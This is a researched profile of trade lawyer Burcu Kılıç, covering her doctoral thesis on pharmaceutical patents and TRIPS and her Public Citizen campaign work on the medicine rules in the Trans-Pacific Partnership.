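# Burcu Kılıç: from pharmaceutical patent law to digital trade policy

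## Who is Burcu Kılıç, and what posts has she held?

Burcu Kılıç is a Turkish-born lawyer who works on international trade rules. She first focused on how they affect the price of medicines, and later on how they affect software, data and artificial intelligence. She wrote her doctorate in London on patents and drug innovation, spent about a decade at the US consumer group Public Citizen, and by 2024 had become a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Most English-language publications print her name as Burcu Kilic.

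A patent lawyer who reads trade agreements for their rules on medicines will often find rules on digital trade in the same document. A modern trade agreement usually has a chapter on intellectual property, which affects how long a drug maker can keep cheaper copies off the market. Many now also have a chapter on digital trade (called "e-commerce" in older texts), which limits what governments may demand of companies that handle data or write software. Some of these chapters bar governments from requiring a company to hand over its source code or algorithms, which affects how closely a regulator can inspect an AI system.

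Most of the public record of Kılıç's career consists of short biographies from her employers and hosts, often in nearly the same words. They list the same sequence of posts but give very few dates. They are also promotional. Public Citizen's staff page, *Digital Rights Team*, credits her with the first analyses of three trade agreements then under negotiation, but cites no outside source for the claim. The firmer dates come from her thesis, fellowship announcements and a 2016 interview with her.

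### Ankara, Stockholm and London

Kılıç earned her law degree at Ankara University, in the city where she was born. She then earned two master's degrees, one in information technology law at Stockholm University and one in intellectual property law at Queen Mary University of London, according to her Harvard Kennedy School biography. None of her biographies gives years for these three degrees. She studied the law of computing at Stockholm before she worked on drug prices.

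She stayed at Queen Mary for her doctorate, under the intellectual property scholar Duncan Matthews. Her thesis, *Boosting Pharmaceutical Innovation in the Post-TRIPS Era*, argued that strong patents alone do not produce innovation, and it later became a book. In the acknowledgements, she thanked the British Council and the Swedish Institute for financing her master's studies, and Queen Mary's Centre for Commercial Law Studies for three years of doctoral funding. The thesis is dated February 2011, so she probably began it around the start of 2008. She also taught a course on international and comparative patent law at the university.

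### What patents and TRIPS do

A patent gives an inventor the right, for a fixed number of years, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In return, the inventor must publish how it works. Medicine patents mainly affect price, because the owner can keep exact copies off the market until the patent expires. Other companies can then sell generic versions, and the price usually drops a lot. Supporters argue that a new drug costs a great deal to develop and test but very little to copy, so few companies would pay for trials if a rival could copy the result at once. Critics argue that some patients go without because they cannot afford the higher price, and that companies will neglect diseases whose sufferers have little money.

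A company needs a separate patent in each country where it wants protection, and for most of the twentieth century each country decided for itself which inventions qualified. Some poorer countries chose not to grant patents on medicines as products. India is the best-known case. From the early 1970s it protected only the process for making a drug, so a local company that found another way to make the same molecule could sell it, and a large generic industry grew as a result.

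The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, or TRIPS, took most of that choice away. It came into force in 1995 with the founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and requires every WTO member to offer patents in all fields of technology, including medicines, for at least twenty years from the date of application. Developing countries had until 2000 to comply. Those that had not previously patented medicines as products got another five years, and the poorest countries have longer still. Enforcement set TRIPS apart from earlier treaties on the subject. A government that thinks another has broken the rules can bring a case at the WTO. If it wins and the other government does not comply, it can raise tariffs on that country's goods.

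In the abstract of her thesis, Kılıç called the result a dilemma for developing countries, which had to meet the new standards while protecting the local industries that supplied affordable drugs. The agreement still leaves them some choices, which lawyers call the TRIPS flexibilities. Each country sets its own test of what is new and inventive enough to deserve a patent, so it can refuse one for a minor change to an old drug. It can write exceptions into its law, for instance to let a generic company prepare its application for approval before the patent expires. It can also issue a compulsory licence, which allows someone to make the product without the patent owner's consent. The owner receives a payment, and the applicant must normally have tried to negotiate with the owner first, though a government can skip that step in an emergency. In 2001 the WTO's members declared at Doha that each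 country may choose its own grounds for issuing these licences.

TRIPS also requires governments to protect the trial results that a company submits to a drug regulator against "unfair commercial use", but it doesn't specify for how long. Many later agreements set a fixed period of data exclusivity, during which a generic maker may not rely on the original company's trials to get its own version approved, even if no patent blocks it. Rules that go beyond what TRIPS requires are known as TRIPS-plus, and a country that accepts them in a trade deal gives up a freedom that TRIPS allows. Much of Kılıç's work in the years after her doctorate concerned a trade agreement with such rules.

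### Public Citizen and the Trans-Pacific Partnership

Public Citizen is a non-profit consumer advocacy organisation in Washington, founded by Ralph Nader in 1971. Its Access to Medicines program campaigns for lower drug prices and competition from generics. No biography gives the date Kılıç joined, but Lewinthal's interview with her, *Get to Know Burcu Kiliç*, in the organisation's November/December 2016 newsletter, noted that she had recently passed her fifth anniversary there, so she would have arrived in the second half of 2011, within months of the thesis. She told Lewinthal that she had been working in London with no plan to live in the United States until she saw the job.

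She started as a researcher on international patent law and pharmaceuticals, and by the time of the interview she was the program's research director. Her work was largely advising governments and civil society groups abroad, and it took her to between 20 and 25 countries in five years. She also held a research fellowship at an institute for the economics of innovation at Tshwane University of Technology in South Africa. She said in the interview that she began to cover privacy and data protection as well soon after her first year. That would be around 2012 or 2013, years before "digital rights" appeared in her job title.

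When she arrived, the United States was negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which eventually involved twelve countries. In *Notes from the New Frontier of Power*, an essay from early 2025, Kılıç wrote that these countries made up 40 percent of the world economy and that the agreement "dealt little with traditional trade". Much of it concerned domestic regulation. Public Citizen campaigned against the TRIPS-plus rules on medicines in the intellectual property chapter, including one on biologics, which are drugs made from living cells. A separate chapter covered electronic commerce.

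The twelve governments finished negotiating in October 2015 and signed the text in Auckland on 4 February 2016 (Kılıç's essay has January). The agreement could take effect only if all twelve ratified it within two years or, failing that, if at least six countries that together made up 85 percent of the group's economic output did. The United States accounted for more than half of the group's output, so the agreement could not take effect without approval from Congress, which never voted on it. Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump both opposed the deal in the 2016 presidential campaign, and Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, days after taking office.

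The other eleven countries dropped the condition that had given the United States a veto, suspended 22 provisions and signed the rest in March 2018 as the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which took effect at the end of that year. About half of the suspended provisions concerned intellectual property, including the rules on biologics and test data that health campaigners had fought. The e-commerce chapter barely changed. Kilic, who had worked on both subjects, writes in the same essay that the chapter's rules later went into the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA in 2020. They also went into deals to which the United States is not a party, sometimes with footnotes that had been drafted for the United States alone.

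Kılıç was director of Public Citizen's Digital Rights Program by January 2021. The staff page that gives her that title mentions a United Nations internet forum held in December 2017, so the page cannot be older than that. According to a profile from her Stanford fellowship, Stanford PACS's *Burcu Kilic*, she directed the digital program and the research on access to medicines at the same time, and worked on global access to Covid-19 treatments and vaccines. The profile also lists her as US co-chair of the digital policy committee of the Trans-Atlantic Consumer Dialogue, a forum of American and European consumer groups, and as a council member of the Progressive International, a network of left-wing parties and movements.

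In 2015, while at Public Citizen, Kılıç was named one of the "300 Women Leaders in Global Health", an honour that nearly every biography of her mentions. According to the Graduate Institute's *300 Women Leaders in Global Health*, the list began in November 2014, when Ilona Kickbusch, who directed the Geneva institute's Global Health Programme, asked Twitter users to nominate women for a list of 100. So many more names came in that the institute expanded the list to 300 the following April. Her inclusion shows that people in the field knew her work on health and trade, but it does not reflect a formal assessment of that work.

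### Stanford, Minderoo, CIGI and Harvard

In January 2021 Stanford University's Digital Civil Society Lab named her one of fourteen practitioner fellows for 2021–22 (*DCSL Names Practitioner Fellows 2021-22*, 2021). The fellowship gives civil society workers time to develop an idea, and she held it alongside her job in Washington. Her project was very probably the "Digital Trade Alliance", which Stanford PACS lists among that year's projects without naming a fellow. Its stated aim was to equip digital rights advocates to influence trade talks. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Trade Alliance*, an alliance of digital rights and consumer groups with the same name had existed since 2018, with Public Citizen as its parent organisation.

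From Public Citizen she went to the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy that the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest founded in 2001. She was head of policy for its Frontier Technology initiative, which aimed to reduce the power of large technology companies. According to Minderoo Foundation's *Frontier Technology*, part of the annual report for 2022, the initiative's methods included shareholder resolutions, support for whistleblowers, and help for small Australian publishers who bargained collectively with Google. The foundation was also funding work on an accountability framework for companies that use AI, and it planned to press for more openness in trade negotiations, Kılıç's subject.

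The dates of this job are the largest gap in the chronology. The OECD's speaker page, *Burcu Kilic*, gives her Minderoo title and refers to the Stanford fellowship in the past tense, so she probably held the job in 2022 or later. When she left is less clear. Grogan reported in *Barrister and businessman Allan Myers to replace Forrests as chair of Minderoo* that Minderoo cut about 100 jobs in 2024 and narrowed its work from more than ten initiatives to three, none of them on technology. She could have left then, but no source connects her departure with the cuts.

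She was already a senior fellow at CIGI when Harvard announced its technology and human rights fellows for 2024–25. None of her biographies includes the date of her CIGI appointment. Jim Balsillie, a former co-chief executive of the company behind the BlackBerry phone, founded CIGI in Waterloo, Ontario, in 2001. It publishes research on global governance, much of which now concerns technology. Its *Publications* page lists programmes on the global risks of AI, military AI and digital policy.

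The Harvard fellowship was at the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, since renamed the Carr-Ryan Center. Its theme that year was "Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy", after the work of Shoshana Zuboff, who directed the programme with the philosopher Mathias Risse. Surveillance capitalism is Zuboff's term for business models built on collecting personal data and selling the use of it, and Kılıç has made the idea central to her writing on trade. Under the terms in the Carr-Ryan Center's *Technology and Human Rights Fellowship*, fellows receive no salary and serve one academic year, from September to June. Kılıç is not on the lists of fellows for 2025–26 and 2026–27, so her term almost certainly ended in June 2025.

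George Washington University's faculty page, *Burcu Kilic*, lists her as a part-time professorial lecturer but gives no dates. It still describes her as a Harvard fellow, which suggests that nobody has updated it since about the time of that fellowship. Metaverse Safety Week's page, *Burcu Kilic*, also undated, lists an advisory role at XRSI, a group concerned with safety in virtual reality.

As of December 2026, she most likely still holds the CIGI fellowship. The latest dated evidence is a notice of 21 November 2025 for her article *From NAFTA to Surveillance Capitalism* (2025), which gives CIGI as her affiliation. She may well also still teach at George Washington, but no dated source confirms it.

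## What did her thesis and book argue about patents and new medicines?

Kılıç begins her 2011 thesis with the history of the German chemical industry because she finds a similar pattern in other countries that now have a strong drug industry. In the nineteenth century, German companies copied British methods of making dyes. They then spent heavily on research, worked closely with universities, and by the early twentieth century led the world in both dyes and drugs. In the other countries, too, companies learned by imitation, under laws that allowed it, and governments tightened patent protection once local companies had inventions of their own. As late as 1988, 49 of the 98 members of the Paris Convention, the main patent treaty before TRIPS, did not allow patents on medicines.

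TRIPS closed most of that route to countries that had not yet caught up, and Kılıç asks what they can still do. She hypothesizes that the right level of patent protection changes as a country develops. Companies still learning to copy drugs need room to do so, while companies that invent new ones need strong patents. She also claims that patents are necessary for local innovation but not sufficient. Without skilled scientists, research money and companies able to use both, a strong patent law mostly protects foreign products.

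She thinks patents matter more for drugs than for almost anything else. Copying an aircraft takes factories and skills that a rival needs years to build, whereas a competent chemist can often work out how to make a pill. Still, calling patents "necessary" fits awkwardly with the history she recounts, in which companies learned their trade without patents on drugs. The claim makes more sense for the later stage, when a company risks its own money on finding new drugs.

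Kılıç mostly uses "developing countries" to mean emerging economies such as India and Brazil, which already have a generic drug industry. She considers it increasingly implausible that a country with little technical capacity could build a strong one under TRIPS.

### Evidence from four countries

The thesis combines legal and economic literature with studies of four countries and one company, the Israeli drug maker Teva. For Israel, Kılıç also interviewed officials, academics, lawyers and people in the local industry. She promised them anonymity, did not record the interviews and does not quote them, so readers cannot tell which claims rest on an interview. Her list of interviewees includes two people from Teva and one from Unipharm, another Israeli generic company. It also includes a lawyer for the international drug industry, but nobody from a foreign drug company.

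On the United States, Kılıç concentrates on two laws. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities own and license patents on discoveries made with federal money. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 made it much easier to sell generics, because a generic company no longer had to repeat the original clinical trials if it could show that its copy was equivalent to the original drug. Owners of original drugs got longer patents to make up for time lost during approval, and the first generic company to challenge a drug's patent got 180 days without competition from other generics. Kılıç credits Hatch-Waxman with creating the modern US generic industry, though she reports complaints that brand companies registered minor patents to delay rivals.

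Japan did not allow patents on drugs as products until 1975, by which time most of its drug companies wanted them. The Japanese patent office later found that the share of companies working on new drugs had risen from 40 to 69 percent. This fits her hypothesis, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new law from the effect of companies' growing skills, which had led them to support it.

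South Korea is a harder case for her argument. It introduced drug patents in 1986, largely because of US pressure, before its companies could invent competitive drugs. The companies lost money at first, then raised their research spending and obtained foreign technology through licences and joint ventures. Her main example is the vaccine against hepatitis B, a major health problem in Korea at the time. Imported vaccine was scarce and expensive, so the government guaranteed a market for a local one. Korean companies adapted foreign technology, launched their own vaccines in the 1990s and exported enough to bring down the international price. She thinks the patents came too early, but the industry still grew. She concludes that companies can learn by collaborating as well as by copying.

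Israel allowed drug patents from the start under its Patents Act of 1967. Kılıç attributes much of Israel's success to public research funding. In 1994 the government paid for about 26 percent of civilian research by business, compared with 10 percent in Ireland and 6 percent in the United Kingdom. Companies in any field could apply for its grants. In the 1990s the government set up incubators, which gave money and management help to scientists who had emigrated from the former Soviet Union and had ideas but no business experience.

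### How Teva grew

Teva began in the early twentieth century as a small drug wholesaler in Jerusalem. By the time of the thesis it was the world's largest generic company and sold two new drugs of its own. Kılıç wanted to know how Teva had done this when Israel granted drug patents throughout the company's main period of growth.

Compulsory licensing is a large part of her answer. Under the 1967 law, an Israeli company could apply for a licence to make a patented medicine at any time after the grant if the owner was not producing enough of it in Israel. The Arab League's boycott of companies that traded with Israel had made many Western drugs hard to get, and the patent office treated these applications as little more than a formality. But it granted few licences. Kılıç argues that the threat of a compulsory licence was usually enough to make foreign owners negotiate if they expected to lose.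 Teva obtained voluntary licences from companies such as Merck and Pfizer, paid them royalties and learned to make their drugs.

The evidence for this step is thin. She relies heavily on a 1990 article in *Patent World* by C. Cohn, who concedes that the facts about such deals are extremely hard to establish. In 1995 a Tel Aviv court began to require proof of a real shortage, and in 2000 Israel narrowed its rules to comply with TRIPS. By then Teva no longer depended on the licences.

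Teva also became good at challenging other companies' patents. Anyone in Israel could oppose a patent before the office granted it, and local generic companies did so routinely. In the United States, Teva sought the 180-day reward. Its patent department first assumed that a patent was valid and looked for a way around it, such as replacing one of a pill's inactive ingredients. If the patent covered the active ingredient, a challenge was often the only option. Kılıç sees a public benefit in such challenges, because defeating a weak patent frees the invention for everyone.

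Her third explanation is lobbying. When the United States pressed Israel for stronger drug protection, Teva and the rest of the local industry helped shape the resulting law. Israel agreed to extend drug patents to make up for slow approvals, but under a formula that kept the extensions as short as possible. The health and finance ministries supported this because they wanted generics sooner. Kılıç compares Teva's influence to that of the big drug companies in Washington, and she recommends that other governments consult their local industry in the same way. *Boosting Pharma Innovation after TRIPS*, a 2014 review on the intellectual property blog IPKat, singled out this advice and said it applies equally to developed countries.

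Both of Teva's new drugs came from Israeli universities and research institutes. Scientists at the Weizmann Institute had worked for years on the compound that became Copaxone, a treatment for multiple sclerosis. In trials it cut relapses by 25 to 30 percent in people at an early stage of the disease. Teva joined in the last decade of the work, with state funds, and paid for the large final trials. It launched Copaxone in 1997, and by 2006 the drug made up 17 percent of the company's sales.

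Azilect, a drug for Parkinson's disease, began with Moussa Youdim, a pharmacologist at the Technion in Haifa. He offered the compound to Teva in 1979, but the company turned him down because it was not yet developing new drugs. Teva returned once its income from American generics had grown, and the drug reached the market after roughly two more decades of work. In both cases the original idea came from outside the company, and public money or profits from copying drugs paid for the innovation.

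### What she recommends

Kılıç advises governments to make extensive use of the TRIPS flexibilities and to fit them to local industry. One example is the test for granting a patent. India refuses to patent a new form of a known substance unless it works significantly better, which makes it harder for a company to prolong a monopoly with small changes. When she wrote, Brazil allowed patents on small improvements because its own companies were more likely to invent those than entirely new drugs. It relied on a special health review of drug applications to prevent abuse. She speaks well of both approaches but acknowledges that the Indian rule may also hurt Indian inventors.

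Under TRIPS, exceptions to a patent must be limited and must not unreasonably conflict with the patent's normal use or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Kılıç thinks that exceptions for research on an invention and for preparing a medicine for an individual patient's prescription can meet this test. She also defends parallel imports, in which a trader buys a patented drug in a country where the owner sells it cheaply and resells it at home.

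Thailand used compulsory licences for HIV and heart drugs in 2006 and 2007, and Brazil used one for an HIV drug in 2007. Brazil had already won price cuts by threatening to issue one. Such a threat works better when a local company can make the drug, so a generic industry strengthens a government's position even if the government never issues a licence. TRIPS created a separate problem for countries without such an industry by restricting exports of medicines made under these licences. WTO members agreed to waive that restriction in 2003.

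The rest of her advice concerns the national innovation system, the network of companies, universities, public agencies and rules through which a country produces and uses knowledge. She wants governments to fund early research and small companies, help universities turn discoveries into products, and reform agencies that do not work together. She advises companies to develop treatments for diseases that local scientists already understand or that local patients need treated.

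One of her examples is Cipla, an Indian generic company that combined three AIDS drugs in one pill in 2001. Cipla charged about $600 a year, when comparable treatment in the United States or Europe cost $10,000 to $15,000. The example shows what skilled imitators can do, but Cipla could combine drugs from three other companies only because India did not yet grant patents on medicines as products.

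She is more doubtful about the promise by supporters of TRIPS that stronger patents would attract foreign investment. Brazil brought its law into line with TRIPS years before India did and had capable drug companies, yet it drew much less foreign drug research than India or China.

### How well the argument holds up

Edward Elgar published Kılıç's thesis as a book in 2014. The book keeps most of the thesis's structure but has no separate chapter on TRIPS. IPKat called it "a lovely little book" in a friendly review that mostly described the contents. The *European Intellectual Property Review* carried a two-page notice in January 2016. The publisher quotes one sentence from that notice, which calls the book "very readable and well written" and an interesting addition to the literature.

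Some readers of the blog objected to the policies she defends. One complained that high American prices subsidise cheap medicines in India, and another accused Indian companies of copying without investing. This is the usual objection to letting countries imitate. Her cases do not settle it, because they concern what helps a country catch up and cannot show what would happen to research elsewhere if many countries copied at once.

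A weakness closer to Kılıç's own question is that she studied only successes. She chose the four countries partly because the literature already treated them as success stories. Without a country that tried similar policies and failed, it is hard to know which policies mattered. Israel gives some reason for caution, because other Israeli drug companies had the same patent law and could apply for the same grants, but only Teva became a giant.

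It is also unclear how much of Israel's experience would apply elsewhere. Teva had world-class research institutes nearby, a steady supply of immigrant scientists, and a US generic market that opened just as it was ready to expand. The legal rule that Kılıç considers so important to Teva's growth is also harder to use now, because TRIPS forbids countries to treat patents differently depending on whether the product is imported or made locally. The United States challenged a Brazilian rule on local production at the WTO on this basis, and the two governments settled without a ruling. Kılıç recognises that Israel's conditions were unusual and says no single model fits every country. She points to Indian companies that expanded by similar methods, but those companies developed when India did not grant product patents on medicines.

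On 31 October 2024 the European Commission fined Teva €462.6 million for abusing its dominant position to protect its drug Copaxone. Teva said it would appeal. Its basic European patent on the drug had run until 2015, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Pharma firm Teva ‘gamed’ EU patent system* (2024). The Commission found that Teva had surrounded that patent with "divisional" patents, which an applicant obtains by splitting an earlier application into several. De Coninck explains in *European Commission fines Teva €462.6 million for antitrust abuse* that when rivals challenged a patent, Teva withdrew it before there could be a ruling against it. Rivals then still had to deal with the related patents. The Associated Press (2024) reported that the Commission also found Teva had spread misleading information about a competing drug from Synthon, the only other company with an authorised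 version in Europe.

The patent expertise that Kılıç admired was part of the Commission's case, which relied on documents from in-house lawyers who had helped to design the strategy, according to Stibbe's *If you have nothing nice to say*. In her thesis, Kılıç had already noted that Copaxone's first patent expired during development and that the later ones were very similar to it. She criticised multinational companies for prolonging monopolies in this way, but not Teva.

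The decision does not disprove her account of how Teva grew, and it fits her view that a company wants stronger protection once it has inventions of its own. But it weakens her advice to let local industry help write patent law. A generic drug company usually wants cheaper drugs sooner, as patients do. Once it earns much of its money from a patented drug, it has reason to want the opposite, and a government that still relies on its advice may end up with a law that keeps prices high.

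## What did she do on access to medicines at Public Citizen?

In her thesis, Kılıç had advised developing countries to use the freedom that TRIPS left them. At Public Citizen she tried to stop new trade agreements from taking it away. She told Lewinthal in 2016 that she advised governments, international organisations and civil society groups on promoting generic competition and lowering drug costs. Of the 20 to 25 countries she had visited for the job, she singled out Vietnam, where she had been ten times.

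Much of the advice on the TPP took the form of charts. Public Citizen published them for seven of the negotiating countries, and Kılıç wrote at least six of them with Peter Maybarduk, who directed the medicines program. The governments kept their drafts secret, so each chart compared a leaked US proposal with the country's own law, clause by clause, and showed what would have to change.

In the Malaysian chart in *Dangers for Access to Medicines in the Trans-Pacific Free Trade Agreement*, Kiliç and Maybarduk (2011) pointed out that the United States wanted other countries to allow patents on surgical methods. US law allows such patents but protects doctors from being sued over them, and the proposal left that protection out. One row of the chart mistakenly cites Legislative Decree 1072, a Peruvian law, in the column for Malaysian law.

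### How data exclusivity delays a biosimilar

For a set number of years, data exclusivity stops a rival from relying on the original company's trials. The rival could repeat the trials, but that is expensive, and Kılıç and Maybarduk argue that repeating tests on people unnecessarily breaches medical ethics.

The fiercest dispute in the TPP talks concerned biologics. The United States wanted twelve years of exclusivity for them, as in its own law. In their July 2015 article *Decision Time on Biologics Exclusivity*, Kilic and Pine explained that many people misread that law. For the first four years after a biologic's approval, a rival may not apply to sell a close follow-on version, called a biosimilar. For the next eight, which lawyers call market exclusivity, the rival may apply but the regulator may not approve the product. If rivals had to wait twelve years to apply, the time needed for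 review would extend the monopoly to 13 or 14 years.

Market exclusivity matters when it outlasts the patent. Suppose a company applies for a patent on a biologic in 2000, so the patent expires in 2020. Development and trials take until 2014, when the regulator approves the drug. Five years of exclusivity would end in 2019 and make no difference. Eight years would keep biosimilars out until 2022, two years after the patent expires, and twelve years would keep them out until 2026. If the country spends $50 million a year on the drug and a biosimilar would cut that by 30 percent, the eight-year term costs it $30 million and the twelve-year term $90 million.

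Data exclusivity matters even more where the company has no patent, perhaps because it never applied for one in that country. It is also harder to remove, because a rival can ask a court to cancel a weak patent but has no similar way to challenge exclusivity, as Gleeson, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) note in *The Trans Pacific Partnership Agreement, intellectual property and medicines*, which Kılıç co-wrote.

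When Kılıç and Courtney Pine, a colleague at Public Citizen, published their article, trade ministers were about to meet in Hawaii to choose between twelve, eight or five years of special protection, or none. Kılıç and Pine argued that eight years, which looked like a compromise, would lengthen protection in nine of the twelve countries. It would also prevent the United States from cutting its own period to seven years, as President Obama's budgets had repeatedly asked Congress to do.

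The final text gave governments a choice between providing at least eight years of exclusivity for biologics and providing at least five years plus other measures to "deliver a comparable outcome in the market". Public Citizen had already rejected this kind of formula. Its *Access to Medicine Archives* list a memo titled "5+3 Still Makes 8" from the week before the deal.

Australia and New Zealand said their existing five-year terms were enough, because biosimilars took longer than that to arrive. Smith Díaz concluded in *Trans-Pacific Partnership's Data Exclusivity Provisions and Their Implications for Access to Medicines* that New Zealand would probably have to lengthen its term.

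### Patents on variations of a known drug

A drug's first patent usually covers its active ingredient. The company may later apply for other patents, such as on a slow-release tablet or on the drug's use against a second disease, and each lasts twenty years from its own application. These later patents do not extend the first one, so when it expires, a rival may in principle sell the original version for its original use. But the rival may have to work around dozens of other patents or fight them in court, and by then doctors may prescribe the newer version. Critics call this use of later patents evergreening. Gleeson and colleagues cite research that found 108 patents and applications connected with two related HIV drugs, enough to prolong the monopoly by twelve years.

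A country can limit evergreening through its test for granting a patent. The 2011 US proposal would have ruled out a test like India's, which Kılıç had defended in her thesis. The proposal would have required patents for new forms, new uses and new methods of using a known product, even if the change did not make the product more effective.

Kılıç returned to the subject after WikiLeaks published a later draft in October 2014. In *What Is Patentable Under the Trans-Pacific Partnership?*, Kilic, Brennan and Maybarduk (2015) distinguished between two ways a country can refuse a patent. It can exclude a whole subject, such as plants, or it can find that an invention fails a test such as newness or usefulness. On exclusions, the United States had dropped its demand for patents on medical procedures but still wanted them for inventions related to plants, which the three lawyers thought could harm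 farmers who save and exchange seed. On the tests, governments were still arguing about how to define usefulness, and a clause that allowed evergreening remained. The lawyers called the chapter a bad bargain for public health.

Under the American test of usefulness, a company could patent research tools such as cell lines, and other laboratories might then need its permission to use them. According to a Public Citizen memo, eight countries opposed the provision.

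The final agreement was milder. It left out new forms and required each country to offer patents for at least one of three things: new uses of a known product, new methods of using it, or new processes of using it. Morris (2017), in *Much Ado About the TPP’s Effect on Pharmaceuticals*, lists Kılıç's paper among the critics' work and argues that choices like this one made the effect on drug prices much less certain than the critics claimed. But Morris observes that most countries with US trade agreements have not made full use of such choices, possibly because they fear retaliation. If so, Kılıç had reason to worry about the wording even where it gave governments a choice.

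### Why one text would affect countries differently

The study by Deborah Gleeson, Joel Lexchin, Ruth Lopert and Kılıç, printed in 2018, covered all twelve TPP countries. For each one, they asked whether the final text would require a change in the law, how long the country had to make it, and what earlier research suggested about the effect on access to medicines. They examined six obligations: patents on new uses, two kinds of patent extension for official delays, exclusivity for ordinary drugs, exclusivity for biologics, and patent linkage. Linkage ties a generic's approval to the patents on the original drug, so the patent owner can try to block the generic before it goes on sale.

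| Country | GDP per person, 2015 (US$) | Obligations that might require a new law | Longest transition period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 56,291 | 0 | – |
| United States | 56,116 | 0 | – |
| Singapore | 52,889 | 0 | – |
| Canada | 43,316 | 1 | – |
| New Zealand | 37,808 | 2 | none |
| Japan | 34,524 | 1 | none |
| Brunei | 30,555 | 4 | 4 years |
| Chile | 13,416 | 0 | – |
| Malaysia | 9,768 | 4 | 5 years |
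| Mexico | 9,005 | 4 | 5 years |
| Peru | 6,027 | 4 | 10 years |
| Vietnam | 2,111 | 6 | 10 years |

Most of the richer countries already had these rules, so they would mainly have lost the freedom to relax them later. Five of the six countries the study classed as developing would have had to write new rules, and they had less money to absorb higher drug prices and fewer officials to run a more complicated system. The transition periods gave them time, but most ended on a fixed date whether or not the country had grown richer.

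Wealth explains only part of the pattern. Chile needed no changes because it had already accepted similar rules, including in a trade agreement with the United States that took effect in 2004. New Zealand had no such agreement and faced more changes than any other rich country.

Gleeson and colleagues are less sure of the cost. Their best evidence comes from Jordan, which introduced data exclusivity in 2001. Oxfam found that this and other TRIPS-plus rules had delayed generic versions of 79 percent of the medicines launched there between 2002 and 2006. But Jordan adopted several rules at about the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

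For Australia, they cite an estimate that biosimilars of ten expensive biologics would have saved the government A$205 million in 2013–14. That figure measures the savings from competition, not the cost of three more years of exclusivity, which would delay only those biosimilars that patents were not already blocking.

Kılıç's part in the study is also a reason for some caution, because her employer had campaigned against the agreement and several of the judgements about national law rest on her own charts. But the basic comparison is easy to check against the treaty and each country's statutes.

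Developing countries also had a reason to sign. The World Bank predicted that the agreement would make Vietnam's economy 10 percent larger by 2030 and Malaysia's 8 percent. Gleeson and colleagues reply that such models leave out the cost of stronger patents and assume full employment.

### The case for longer exclusivity

Supporters of the US position point to the cost of research. In Morris's summary of their case, patients in rich countries, above all the United States, pay for most new drugs, and an ageing America may not be able to carry that cost alone. If other countries protect drugs for longer, they contribute more. Common standards also make it cheaper for companies to launch a drug in many countries. For biologics, the industry also argued that exclusivity protects a company's investment when the patent fails, because a biosimilar is not identical to the original and may fall just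 outside the patent.

Kilic and Pine respond by citing a 2009 US Federal Trade Commission finding that companies did not need twelve years of exclusivity to invest in biologics. On launches, they cite an industry survey in which market size mattered most to how soon a company applied for approval.

They are less convincing when they cite the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue that monopolists do not innovate. Arrow compared an invention's value to a monopolist with its value to an inventor who licenses it to competing firms, and assumed that the inventor could collect royalties. His result does not determine how long exclusive rights should last.

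Gleeson and colleagues add that, contrary to the promise of local investment, drug companies do not invest more in developing countries that adopt data exclusivity. This does not settle the supporters' stronger argument, that higher sales around the world pay for more research in places like Boston or Basel.

Philip Stevens, director of the Geneva Network, a research and advocacy group, disputed the claim that longer exclusivity would strain health budgets. An Australian submission had warned that even eight years for biologics could cost taxpayers hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Will Increasing the Term of Data Exclusivity for Biologic Drugs*, Stevens looked at two countries that had lengthened protection for medicines. Canada went from effectively no protection to eight years in 2006, and by 2011 drugs had slipped from 17.4 to 17.1 percent of its health spending. Japan went from six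 years to eight in 2007. Its drug share rose from 19.9 to 20.8 percent, but Stevens judged that this growth was in line with overall health spending. He conceded that changes in purchasing or the expiry of old patents might explain the results.

His data also end too early. A Japanese drug approved in 2007 would have been protected until 2013 under the old rule, so if the change applied only to new approvals, the two extra years would begin after his data end. Canada is a better test, but even there the new rule could make a difference by 2011 only for recent drugs that had no patent in force.

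Broader evidence on prices tends to support Kılıç's position. A working paper posted by infojustice, a site on intellectual property and the public interest, found that across 42 countries the price of imported drugs rose 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points faster where data exclusivity applied. This is a correlation, and countries with such rules may differ in other ways. *Negotiating Health and Autonomy* (2024), a review of empirical studies, concluded that data exclusivity delays generics and raises prices without increasing local innovation. Its publisher, the South Centre, is an organisation of developing countries, most of which have opposed these rules.

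### What the campaign achieved

When the eleven remaining countries revived the agreement as the CPTPP, they suspended most of the rules Kılıç had fought: the requirement to patent new uses, both kinds of patent extension, and exclusivity for ordinary drugs and biologics. They kept patent linkage, which Brunei, Malaysia and Vietnam did not yet have. *The potential impact of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, a study of hepatitis C treatment in Thailand, notes that the members could agree to restore the suspended rules.

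The US withdrawal was the most direct cause of the suspension. Several governments had made concessions to gain access to the American market and no longer had a reason to honour them. The earlier fight over biologics may have contributed to the withdrawal. The drug industry called the final biologics rule a failure, and its allies in Congress wanted changes, which made it harder for Obama to get the agreement approved in 2016.

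Public Citizen told its members that its medicines group had helped make drug prices a sticking point in the final TPP deal. Drug exclusivity did hold up the last round of talks in October 2015, but many others had also worked to make it an issue. Public Citizen made its first joint comments on the TPP in May 2011, before Kılıç arrived, with seven other groups including Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam America. People interviewed for *Defending access to medicines in regional trade agreements* dated the informal coalition of health groups to 2010.

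Governments also had reasons to resist stronger patent rules. For *What Generates Attention to Health in Trade Policy-Making* (2020), Townsend, Friel and colleagues interviewed 25 politicians, officials, lobbyists and academics about Australia's position. They found that ministers wanted to protect the country's popular subsidised drug scheme, and that the local generics industry and the government's economic advisers also opposed stronger rules.

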